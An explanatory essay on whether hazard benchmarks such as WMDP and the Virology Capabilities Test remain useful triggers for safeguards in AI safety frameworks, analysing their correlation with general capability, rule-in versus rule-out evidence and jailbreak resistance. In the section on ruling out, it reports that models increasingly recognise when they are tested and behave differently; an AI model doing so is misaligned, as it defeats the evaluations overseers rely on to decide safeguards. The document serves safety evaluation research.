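# Do hazard tests that track general capability still work as tripwires in AI safety frameworks?

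## How safety frameworks use hazard tests

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that first proposed such policies. The dangers they most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The two main sorts of safeguard are restricting what users can get out of a model, for instance by training it to refuse some requests, and protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who obtains them can undo the restrictions. Frameworks began as voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 now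 requires large developers to publish one and explain how they define and assess their thresholds.

Strong safeguards are expensive and hinder legitimate users, so developers do not want them on every model. Developers run hazard tests to find out which models need them. These tests measure knowledge or skill that could help cause severe harm, and a higher score means greater potential danger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies and governments partly rely on such evaluations for highly consequential decisions about releasing models.

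### From a test result to a safeguard

The reasoning behind a framework is conditional. In the general form that Holden Karnofsky (2024) gives in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development until they are. His worked example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that can meet neither condition should not even keep the model.

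Part of the appeal is political, because people can sign up without first agreeing on whether or when the dangerous capability will arrive. Those who think it is imminent can expect the commitment to produce safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away or will never come can expect the commitment to require little more than the testing.

A developer tests its model, usually before release and often during training too. It compares the results with cut-off scores chosen to represent the dangerous level of ability, then judges whether the model has reached that level or may have reached it. If so, it applies the stronger safeguards. The judgment is a separate step because no single test is conclusive. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual procedure as a variety of tests followed by analysis of the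 results, since tests vary widely in cost and strength of evidence.

Developers cannot test a model continuously, so it might pass the dangerous level between one round of tests and the next. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the common remedy, a safety buffer. The developer sets the test's cut-off at a level the model should reach some months, or some amount of training computation, before it reaches the dangerous level. A model that crosses this cut-off is probably not dangerous yet. Developers intend the test to go off early, and any criticism that it goes off too early has to take that into account.

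### The capability, the wording and the score

The X in the conditional is usually called a tripwire. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, defines a tripwire as a capability dangerous enough to threaten catastrophe, so that a model with it needs strong safeguards even if they are costly. His criteria for choosing tripwires include a plausible account of how the capability leads to harm and very high potential damage. For damage, he looked for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. The safeguards should also be hard enough to build that they need advance planning. Finally, the capability should be one that might emerge relatively soon, and its description should be able to guide test design.

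Under this definition, the tripwire is the capability itself. Arguments about hazard tests often go wrong because people use "tripwire" to mean the test, or the sentence in the framework that describes the capability.

Safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are written descriptions of the level of ability at which stronger safeguards are due. For the ability to coach an untrained person through making a biological weapon, OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy referred to significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. (Anthropic has revised the policy several times since; its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.) A model has this ability to some degree,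 or lacks it, whether or not anyone has checked, but developers choose the words that define the threshold. Two assessors could agree about everything a model does in the laboratory and still disagree about whether its help is "meaningful".

The test score, typically the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, is a proxy for capability. According to the Google DeepMind paper, developers cannot observe whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, but they can observe whether the model helps that amateur pass a multiple-choice test on the subject. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that capability is itself only an indirect proxy for risk, since the harm also depends on who uses the model and what other obstacles they face.

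How closely a hazard test matches the tripwire capability depends on the test, and Karnofsky orders the options from most informative to most practical. The ideal would be an experiment in which determined people without expertise try to make and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without. No one can run that experiment, but an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI help, can approximate it with laboratory work of similar difficulty on a harmless organism. Such trials are slow and expensive. Researchers can also have a human expert play a future AI adviser, see where novices get stuck, and turn the transcripts into quick automated questions. The most practical option is to ask the model questions about biology or chemistry. This was the most common kind of test when Karnofsky wrote in 2024, and he made clear that answering such questions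 is strictly easier than what the tripwire capability requires.

He also proposed that developers describe a "limit eval" for each tripwire, meaning the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run and use for a decision. For example, the model might have to walk an amateur all the way through a safe task that is as difficult as producing a weapon of mass destruction. A model that succeeded might still lack the real-world capability, but the developer would have no practical way left to check, so it should act on the strong possibility that the model has the capability.

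### Two hazard tests

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public test of knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) published 4,157 questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. The set in current use is somewhat smaller. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions, and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, gives about 1,990 on cybersecurity. Each question has four answer options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from accounts of how an attacker might proceed, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

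A public test of dangerous knowledge could spread that knowledge. Li and colleagues therefore asked about the precursors, neighbours and some components of the dangerous material, and removed whatever their experts flagged as sensitive. This is why the test's name contains the word "proxy". To check the proxy, they privately gave two models 122 biology questions judged too sensitive to publish, both before and after applying a technique meant to erase hazardous knowledge. In each case, accuracy on the private questions was close to accuracy on the public ones. The check is useful but narrow, because it involved only two models and connects milder knowledge with more dangerous knowledge, without connecting either to the ability to make anything.

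Li and colleagues also designed WMDP to measure "unlearning", the deliberate removal of knowledge from a trained model, so they needed a score that would fall when the removal worked.

The Virology Capabilities Test comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety. Its questions concern practical troubleshooting, the kind of help a virologist wants when an experiment has failed and the textbook does not explain why. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the version released in July 2026, which has 279 questions, 172 of them requiring the model to interpret an image. Each question offers between four and ten statements, and the model must select every true one and no false one. If Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ the set that the model selects, then

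accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ],

where N is the number of questions and the bracket counts 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. There is no partial credit. A model that marked statements true or false at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question about one time in 1,000, so luck contributes far less here than it does on WMDP. Human experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no image. Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52%.

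That result also shows how much the judging step can matter. Beam more than doubled the experts' score, but Reflection still rated it "Limited" for biological weapons because it assesses the risk a model adds beyond that of comparable open models, and several of those had scored about as well. Meta reasoned similarly about its Code World Model. The effective cut-off in these cases is other models' performance, which rises every few months. A developer with a fixed cut-off might have judged the same 52% quite differently.

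### Ruling out and ruling in

A hazard test can provide rule-out evidence, which indicates that a model is below a capability threshold, or rule-in evidence, which indicates that it is above. Tests that provide good rule-out evidence often provide poor rule-in evidence.

Most hazard tests check for a prerequisite for dangerous capabilities. Someone who can guide a novice through difficult virology must know a fair amount of virology, so a model that fails a test of that knowledge very probably cannot do the guiding. Passing is weaker evidence that it can, because plenty of people know virology but could not talk a novice through it. Li and colleagues write that a model with a low WMDP score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the necessary sequence of steps.

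Failing a hazard test can be much more informative than passing it. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 models have the dangerous capability, and that 98 of those pass the test, as do 540 of the 900 harmless models. Only two of the 362 models that fail are dangerous, or about 0.6%, so failing is very reassuring. Of the 638 that pass, 98 are dangerous, or about 15%, which is not much above the 10% the developer would have assumed without testing. If the harmless models improve until 855 of them pass, the share of dangerous models among those passing drops to about 10%, and the developer learns almost nothing from a pass.

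Anthropic builds the distinction into its scoring. For a set of computational biology tasks in the *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card*, outside partners helped Anthropic set a lower and an upper bound. A score below the lower bound means the model clearly cannot do the task, a score above the upper bound means it is succeeding, and a score between them is inconclusive. The model scored below the lower bound on four of the six tasks, which Anthropic counted towards ruling out the next threshold. Even if a model scores above the upper bound, success at the task may still fall far short of the capability the framework describes.

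A low score can rule out a dangerous capability only if the model has shown what it can do. The score may instead reflect a poor prompt, missing tools or a refusal to answer. On the virology test, for example, Reflection counts any response that does not match the answer key as wrong, including refusals. Karnofsky therefore wants experienced researchers to have the time and resources to get the best performance they can from a model before anyone relies on its failure. METR found commitments of this kind in seven of the twelve frameworks. The problem may be getting worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and can behave differently when they do.

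Karnofsky warned in 2024 that easy tests would stop providing reassurance as models improved, without yet giving clear signs of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reports that the company is now in that position. Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes do not make a strong case that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Slower studies have not resolved the ambiguity, partly because more powerful models are available by the time the results arrive. A developer in this zone needs a default, and Anthropic has defaulted to caution. In May 2025 it put stronger safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out the need for them.

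Scores on many hazard tests rise almost in step with general capability. Meta built its Code World Model to write and reason about code, for example, yet the model answered 78.1% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Critics conclude that when a model crosses a cut-off, its developer learns only that the model is more capable overall, which the developer already knew, and nothing about safety. Defenders reply that a trigger only has to show when a dangerous level may have arrived, and that a predictable score can do this if the danger itself grows with general capability. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet at the leading edge, even puts a general capability threshold ahead of any hazard test. Whether the critics are right depends on how close the correlation is, and on whether a test that adds nothing to what a developer knows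 about a model can still show when to act.

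## How closely hazard scores follow general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) condensed each model's general capability into one number and checked how closely scores on a wide range of AI safety benchmarks, including WMDP, followed it. They wanted to find out which benchmarks allow what they called safetywashing. Their worry was that a developer could train a larger model, see its score rise on a benchmark labelled "safety", and advertise the rise as progress on safety.

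### The general capability score

Their main sample was 26 chat models with publicly available weights, the smallest with half a billion parameters and the largest with 180 billion. They collected each model's scores on twelve ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU (academic knowledge), MedQA (medical exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (common sense). Let xᵢⱼ be the score of model i on benchmark j. The first step puts all the benchmarks on the same scale:

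zᵢⱼ = (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ) / sⱼ,

where x̄ⱼ and sⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of benchmark j across the models. Without this step, a benchmark on which scores vary widely would count for more than the others.

The second step is principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising many measurements with a few. It gives the weighted sum of the twelve columns that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. Each model's value on it is the general capability score:

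gᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ zᵢⱼ,

where the squares of the weights wⱼ add up to 1 and the weights make the variance of g as large as possible. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, this one sum captures most of the differences between them. In this sample it captured 70.8% of the variance. Each rescaled benchmark has a variance of 1, so the twelve together have a variance of 12, and the single score accounts for about 8.5 of it.

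The score only compares a model with the others in the sample. With equal weights, a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, and the smallest model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat, scored −7.56.

The third step compares this score with a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues ranked the models on both and calculated Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is

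ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (m(m² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks and m is the number of models. A value of 1 (or 100%, as Ren and colleagues write it) means that the two orders are identical, −1 means that one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean that they are unrelated. Because only the order counts, the method still works when scores flatten out near a benchmark's maximum. The result is the benchmark's capability correlation.

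They also correlated each benchmark with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. When developers had not published this figure, the researchers estimated it as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). That gave them estimates for 21 of the 26 chat models.

### Results for WMDP and for jailbreaks

Before computing correlations, Ren and colleagues flipped scores where necessary so that a higher number always meant a safer model. A model that answers more WMDP questions correctly therefore gets a lower safety score, which is why WMDP's results have minus signs. Measured by accuracy instead, the biology correlation is +87.5%, meaning that more capable models tend to answer more questions about hazardous biology correctly.

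A useful comparison is with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Ren and colleagues used three kinds, each aimed at getting models to produce harmful behaviours from a standard list of 410. The attacks were prompts that people had written and shared online, prompts that another language model wrote and refined (TAP), and strings of characters that an algorithm had optimised (GCG). The safety score is the share of attacks that fail. The last column of the table gives results for a separate sample of 27 base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as chat assistants.

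| Test | Capability correlation, chat models | Compute correlation, chat models | Capability correlation, base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | −87.5% | −91.1% | −92.5% |
| WMDP chemistry | −81.1% | −83.0% | −90.8% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | −86.0% | −85.7% | −88.4% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% | −79.2% |
| TAP jailbreaks | −42.8% | −22.5% | −78.7% |
| GCG jailbreaks | −28.4% | −9.2% | −61.5% |

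WMDP as a whole has a correlation of 88.6% with the general capability score, ignoring the sign. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. For comparison, they report that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that aim to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%, and that pairs of ordinary AI benchmarks in their chat sample correlate at 67.5% on average. The 67.5% is not quite a fair comparison for WMDP, because the capability score is a sum of twelve benchmarks, which is less noisy than any one of them and so tends to correlate better with other tests. A fairer comparison is each of the twelve benchmarks' own correlation with the score, which ranges from 61.5% for MATH, a set of mathematics problems, to 89.7% for MedQA. Only three of the twelve follow the score more closely than WMDP does, although all twelve helped to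 determine it and WMDP did not.

Jailbreak scores correlate strongly with general capability in base models, but much more weakly in chat models. Even when Ren and colleagues asked for the harmful behaviour directly, without a jailbreak, the correlation was −65.5% in base models and only −18.2% in chat models. The likely reason is refusal training. Base models have had little or none, so whether they produce something harmful depends mostly on whether they can. Chat models have had varying amounts, depending on their developers' priorities, and this variation has little to do with general capability. The correlation for WMDP is nearly the same in both samples (−90.6% overall in base models, −88.6% in chat models), which suggests that refusal training hardly affects it.

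Other work supports this explanation. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) reports that models almost never refuse WMDP's multiple-choice chemistry questions, which are too mild to trigger their safeguards. The paper also turned these questions into open-ended requests and compared four models' knowledge with their willingness to comply. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored similarly on knowledge, with 70–75% accuracy, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%.

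*PropensityBench* (2025) found a similar separation in newer models. It measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions as agents in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and self-proliferation. Safety on this measure had a correlation of about 0.10 with a widely used rating of general ability based on people's votes on models' answers. Some measures of behaviour are less independent of capability. In Ren and colleagues' chat models, resistance to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) had a capability correlation of −66.8%. They conclude that nobody should guess a benchmark's correlation from what it is supposed to measure.

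### Why WMDP passed the safetywashing test

Ren and colleagues judged tests like WMDP "not prone to safetywashing", though critics can easily read these results as evidence against it.

The direction of the correlation explains the verdict. A developer can pass off a larger model as a safer one only if the benchmark score improves with size, as it does on several well-known benchmarks. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a capability correlation of +81.2%, and ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, had one of +82.2%. On WMDP, a larger model will normally get a worse safety score. To improve the score, a developer has to suppress the hazardous knowledge, which is what WMDP's designers wanted to encourage. One of those designers, Alexander Pan, also co-wrote *Safetywashing*, but the argument does not depend on his involvement.

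*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the related point that GPT-5 may score worse on a safety benchmark than GPT-2, released in 2019, because GPT-5 can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not. Neither paper treats this as a fault. The safetywashing test does not show whether such a score can guide decisions about safeguards.

### What the correlations leave open

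The hazard rankings differ noticeably from the general capability ranking, even in biology, where the correlation is 87.5%. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that the two rankings have in common, which is about 77% for biology, 74% for cybersecurity and 66% for chemistry. By the formula for ρ, with 26 models and no ties, a correlation of 87.5% means that a model's rank in biology typically differs from its rank in general capability by almost four places (root mean square). The typical difference is between four and five places for chemistry, and would be between ten and eleven if the rankings were unrelated.

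Some of the unshared part is noise. WMDP has only about 400 chemistry questions, so a model that knows half the answers could easily score two or three percentage points higher or lower on a different set of equally hard questions. The biology set is about three times as large, which may partly explain why its correlation is higher. The 34% for chemistry is therefore an upper limit on what the test could measure about chemistry in particular, and the true figure is probably lower.

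The correlations are uncertain. If the 26 models were independent, a standard approximation would put the 95% interval around the 87.5% correlation at roughly 74% to 94%. They were not independent, because eight of them were different sizes of one model, Qwen1.5. Models in such a series share much of their design and training data and differ mainly in scale, so they are likely to rank in order of size on almost any test.

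#### The range of models

The largest model in the sample had 360 times as many parameters as the smallest. A hundred-billion-parameter model does much better than a half-billion-parameter model at nearly everything, so including both raises the correlation between almost any two tests. The same two tests may correlate only weakly among models of similar ability.

There is a textbook formula for this effect. Suppose that hazard scores rise in a straight line with general capability, with the same amount of scatter around the line everywhere, and that the correlation in the full sample is r. In a narrower group, whose spread in general capability is a fraction k of the original, the expected correlation is

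r′ = kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²).

If r is 0.875, halving the spread in general capability reduces the correlation to 0.67, and cutting the spread to a quarter reduces it to 0.41. These values are calculated from the formula, not measured on real models, and the formula applies to ordinary correlations rather than rank correlations, but they show how large the effect can be. In all three cases, a given gain in general capability brings the same expected gain in hazardous knowledge. The correlation falls because general capability varies less while the scatter around that relationship stays the same.

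So a capability correlation depends on the set of models tested as well as on the test. The research organisation Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own data. One benchmark it tracks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models so far apart will rank in a similar order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, a range narrow enough that the order can differ between benchmarks.

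Correlations can also mislead when they are calculated from only a few models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. The rate at which models correctly recognised harmless agent behaviour as harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across twenty. Two of the safety benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other in seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across eighteen models the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from those eighteen, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. None of their benchmarks tests hazardous knowledge, but the same problem would arise if a hazard test's correlation were calculated from a handful of leading models.

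Ren and colleagues' sample is also old. Its strongest models date from the first half of 2024, and they left out closed models for technical reasons. When they added GPT-4o to a version of the general capability score, they found a clear gap between it and every open model they tested. So even in 2024, their correlations did not cover the most capable models, which are the main concern of safety frameworks.

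### Newer evidence on general capability

Later research has mostly confirmed that models that score well on one ordinary benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks in its database, using a set in which every pair shared at least five models. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories (Epoch AI's notes on method swap the last two figures). A coding test therefore predicts performance in mathematics almost as well as another mathematics test does.

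This agreement is the basis for the Epoch Capabilities Index, a newer kind of general capability score. Instead of a weighted sum, the index uses a model of how ability and difficulty combine. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets it out, the predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

1 / (1 + exp(−αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ))),

where Cₘ is the model's capability, Dᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty and αᵦ is how steeply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting this curve to all the available results gives an estimate for every model, even though no model has taken every benchmark, so the index can compare models released years apart. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

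The index agrees well with Chatbot Arena, a very different measure based on users' votes between the answers of two anonymous models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.918 between the two across 53 models. In 2024, Ren and colleagues had found a correlation of only 62.1% between Chatbot Arena and their own score. Because the two studies used different models and scores, the increase does not show that the relationship has become closer.

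But general capability does not explain all the variation in benchmark scores. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index. The first component explained about half the variance, compared with 70.8% in Ren and colleagues' sample. The second was of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at operating software over many steps and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness". The remaining components were no larger than chance would produce.

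Epoch AI sees two possible reasons why one dimension dominates. There may be a single underlying ability that affects performance on every task, or the abilities may be separate and scores rise together because developers work to improve all of them at once. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. If there is a single ability, any general improvement also increases hazardous knowledge, but if abilities are separate, a developer could improve a model's general capability without adding that knowledge, for instance by leaving virology papers out of the training data.

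Two studies of construct validity, the question of whether a test measures what it claims to, suggest further reasons for caution about the general score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed a large public collection of benchmark results and found that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for model size. Kearns's alternative statistical model, which treats size as an influence on several separate capabilities, fits the data better and more accurately predicts results on benchmarks it was not fitted to. His finding about size matches the table above, where WMDP correlates about as strongly with training compute as with general capability. Ren and colleagues' own general score was almost interchangeable with compute, with a rank correlation of 96.5% in base models. On this reading, much of what they measured is that larger models trained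 on more text remember more, including more hazardous biology.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, studied how the general factor has changed over time. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. Krakauer thinks this figure is inflated because early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. He then split the models by period and used four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 to early 2024, then 80%, and then 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The last period has only four models, so the first component must explain at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks have nothing in common. This makes both the 64% and the size of the fall unreliable, though a fall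 would be expected if developers have begun to specialise.

### Hazard tests among frontier models

Nobody appears to have published the correlation between scores on a hazard test and general capability across recent frontier models alone, so the available evidence is indirect.

*The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025), a talk by a SecureBio researcher, reported that trends in biology tests seem to line up with those in other domains. SecureBio has since released a Bio Capabilities Index, which applies Epoch AI's method to biology tests and could be correlated with Epoch's own index across the models they share. Any two series that rise over time will seem to agree, though, so Cai's observation doesn't show how closely biology scores follow scores in other domains among models released in the same few months.

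Epoch AI's Cyber ECI allows a more detailed comparison for cybersecurity. It adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to the data behind the general index, which includes almost none, and then scores each model on the cybersecurity benchmarks alone. A model whose cyber score is higher than its general score is better at hacking than would be expected from its other results. However, the index is built so that cyber scores rise over time at the same overall pace as general scores. It can therefore show when a particular model's two scores differ, but not whether the two trends differ over the long term.

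Some models' hazard scores do seem to depart from their general capability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used an earlier version of this index, built from about fifteen benchmarks, to assess Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The trend is a line through cyber scores over time, so part of Mythos Preview's lead may reflect a jump in general capability.

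Open-weight models may lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general capability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed frontier on the Cyber ECI. In May, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months on the general index. The two lags should be about equal if hacking ability follows general capability exactly. But the estimates were made several months apart and involve different models, so a difference of two or three months is only weak evidence that hacking ability diverges from general capability.

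It would now be difficult to calculate how closely WMDP scores correlate with general capability among frontier models alone, at least in biology, because strong models score so close together. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports biology scores of about 0.82, 0.82 and 0.84 for three of Amazon's models. With 1,273 questions, each score has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the order of the three models means little. Nova 2.0 Lite scored consistently above the baseline on tests that involve more laboratory procedure, but the WMDP biology scores did not show this difference. WMDP's chemistry questions still separate some models, with accuracy ranging from 58.6% to 78.2% in Reflection AI's comparison.

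The same thing happened in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI found that scores on several of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to the maximum, which hid much of the difference between the two models. If WMDP biology scores correlated weakly with general capability among today's leading models, the reason might simply be that the test is too easy for them. A harder test would give a more meaningful answer. Epoch AI also reviewed the biological risk tests that AI companies use and found that, of the three main benchmarks, all but the Virology Capabilities Test were largely saturated.

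## The argument that these tests add no safety information

If general capability largely predicts a hazard score, a hazard test can look like one more capability benchmark with an alarming name. The mistake of treating two things as different because they have different names, when the measurements reflect the same factor, is called the jangle fallacy. Ren and colleagues warn that some areas of AI safety may be examples of it. No one appears to have published the full case against using hazard tests as triggers, but most of its parts are in circulation. Together they make this argument:

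1. General capability largely predicts a model's hazard score.
2. A developer who already knows how capable a model is learns little from a score it could have predicted.
3. Safety information is information about something other than capability.
4. A test of a model's underlying knowledge gives the same score however good the safeguards on the deployed model are.

Therefore, hazard scores do not inform decisions about safety.

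The first premise is a finding by Ren and colleagues. They come close to the second when they say that GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and QuALITY (questions about long passages) are redundant with general capability and offer little insight beyond it, but they do not say this about WMDP. The third premise stretches their definition of AI safety as a set of research goals that researchers can separate empirically from general progress in capability. The fourth is a reconstruction, though it fits the evidence that refusal training hardly affects WMDP scores.

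The conclusion is also a reconstruction, and Ren and colleagues would probably reject it. They write that benchmarks give developers something to compete on and provide diagnostic information that can guide policy. They also take the WMDP results to mean that the potential for weaponisation rises significantly as models become more capable. The Center for AI Safety's *California AI Legislation*, a newsletter issue that summarises the paper, adds that scaling does not necessarily make models safer, because more powerful models carry more risk of malicious use.

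### Objections to the premises

The claim that general capability predicts hazard scores has the best support of the four, but it describes models as developers have usually built them. A developer can remove virology papers from the training data, or use unlearning afterwards, and the model will know less about hazardous biology than its general capability suggests. Specialised training can have the opposite effect. Developers most need the test when a model differs from its predecessors, because predictions are least reliable then.

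Requiring safety information to be about something other than capability suits a research programme. Ren and colleagues wanted to identify work that makes models safer than they would otherwise have become, so they had good reason to set aside anything that comes with scale alone. A developer choosing safeguards needs to know how much harm someone could do with the model without them, which depends on what the model can do. Critics can reserve the word "safety" for other properties, but they cannot then conclude that the score is irrelevant to decisions about safeguards, because "safety" would mean one thing in the argument's third premise and another in its conclusion.

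The claim that hazard scores don't reflect safeguards is true of refusals, input and output filters, and checks on who is using the model, but not of unlearning or training-data filtering, which change what the model knows. It is useful that the first group doesn't affect the score. If an output filter lowered the hazard score, a developer who added one would see a low score and conclude that the model did not need the filter. Anyone who stole the weights could then run the model without it.

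The conclusion also conflicts with what developers have done. According to the announcement of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those decisions may have been too cautious, but the tests informed them.

### Safety progress and hazard level

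The argument merges two conclusions. The evidence supports the first, that a hazard score does not show safety progress. Suppose a developer's last model scored 60% on WMDP biology and its new one scores 78%. The new model knows more, but the two scores don't show whether the developer strengthened its safeguards, weakened them or left them alone.

An exception is comparing one model before and after unlearning, the use WMDP was designed for. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such controlled comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. They cite research on corruption robustness, where researchers started with metrics that controlled for capability and later moved away from them.

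The correlation does not imply the other conclusion, that a hazard score fails to show how dangerous a model could be. A child's height is largely predictable from age, yet a fairground ride has a height limit because the restraint only holds people above a certain height. The operator learns less from measuring a child whose age is already known, but the child's safety depends on height just as much.

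In fact, a strong correlation with general capability can be a reason to expect a correlation with danger. If hazard scores have a correlation of a with general capability, and real danger has a correlation of b with it, then the correlation between hazard scores and real danger cannot be lower than

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If a and b are both 0.875, the correlation between the test and danger is at least 0.53. If b is only 0.3, the minimum is below zero, so the test's correlation with general capability doesn't guarantee that it tracks danger at all. Nobody appears to have measured b, but anyone who believes that danger rises closely with general capability must accept that a test that tracks general capability also tracks danger, at least moderately.

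Whether a high score means real danger is a separate question from whether the test tracks general capability. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that information is only an early step towards a biological attack, since the attacker must still obtain materials, make the agent in a laboratory and release it. The studies they reviewed include a RAND experiment with 45 participants, in which teams with a language model and the internet did not produce significantly better attack plans than teams with the internet alone. The models in that experiment are long out of date, but the argument about later steps does not depend on them, and it is a good reason not to read a WMDP score as a probability of catastrophe. The same argument would apply to a test of hazardous knowledge that was uncorrelated with general capability.

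### How much a predictable score adds

Conditional information is what a measurement adds to what someone already knows. For the ride operator, it is what measuring the child's height adds once the child has given an age. For a developer who already knows a model's general capability, the information a hazard test adds depends on how much hazard scores vary among equally capable models.

The biology correlation of 0.875 is a rank correlation. Treating it as an ordinary linear one, and assuming the same scatter at every level of capability, the standard deviation of hazard scores among equally capable models is

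√(1 − 0.875²) ≈ 0.48

of the standard deviation among all models. General capability accounts for 77% of the variance, which sounds like nearly everything, but variance is in squared units. On the scale of the scores themselves, knowing a model's general capability only cuts the uncertainty in half. If both measures follow a normal distribution, information theory puts the value of that knowledge at about one bit, or the answer to a single yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

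Equally capable models can still score differently on a hazard test, and whether that variation matters depends on how close the model is to the cut-off. Suppose that scores average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the developer's cut-off is 65%. Among equally capable models, the standard deviation would then be 4.8 points, about half as large.

| General capability | Predicted hazard score | Chance of scoring 65% or more |
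|---|---|---|
| Average | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 standard deviation above average | 58.8% | 10% |
| 1.7 standard deviations above average | 64.9% | 49% |
| 3 standard deviations above average | 76.3% | 99% |

The developer hardly needs to test the first model or the last. For the two in between, the value of testing depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If leaving out necessary safeguards is 19 times as bad as adding unnecessary ones, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance that a model needs them is more than 5%. If 65% is the right cut-off, the model with a 10% chance of reaching it would get strong safeguards without a test. If the developer tests such models, nine out of ten will fall below the cut-off and won't need those safeguards.

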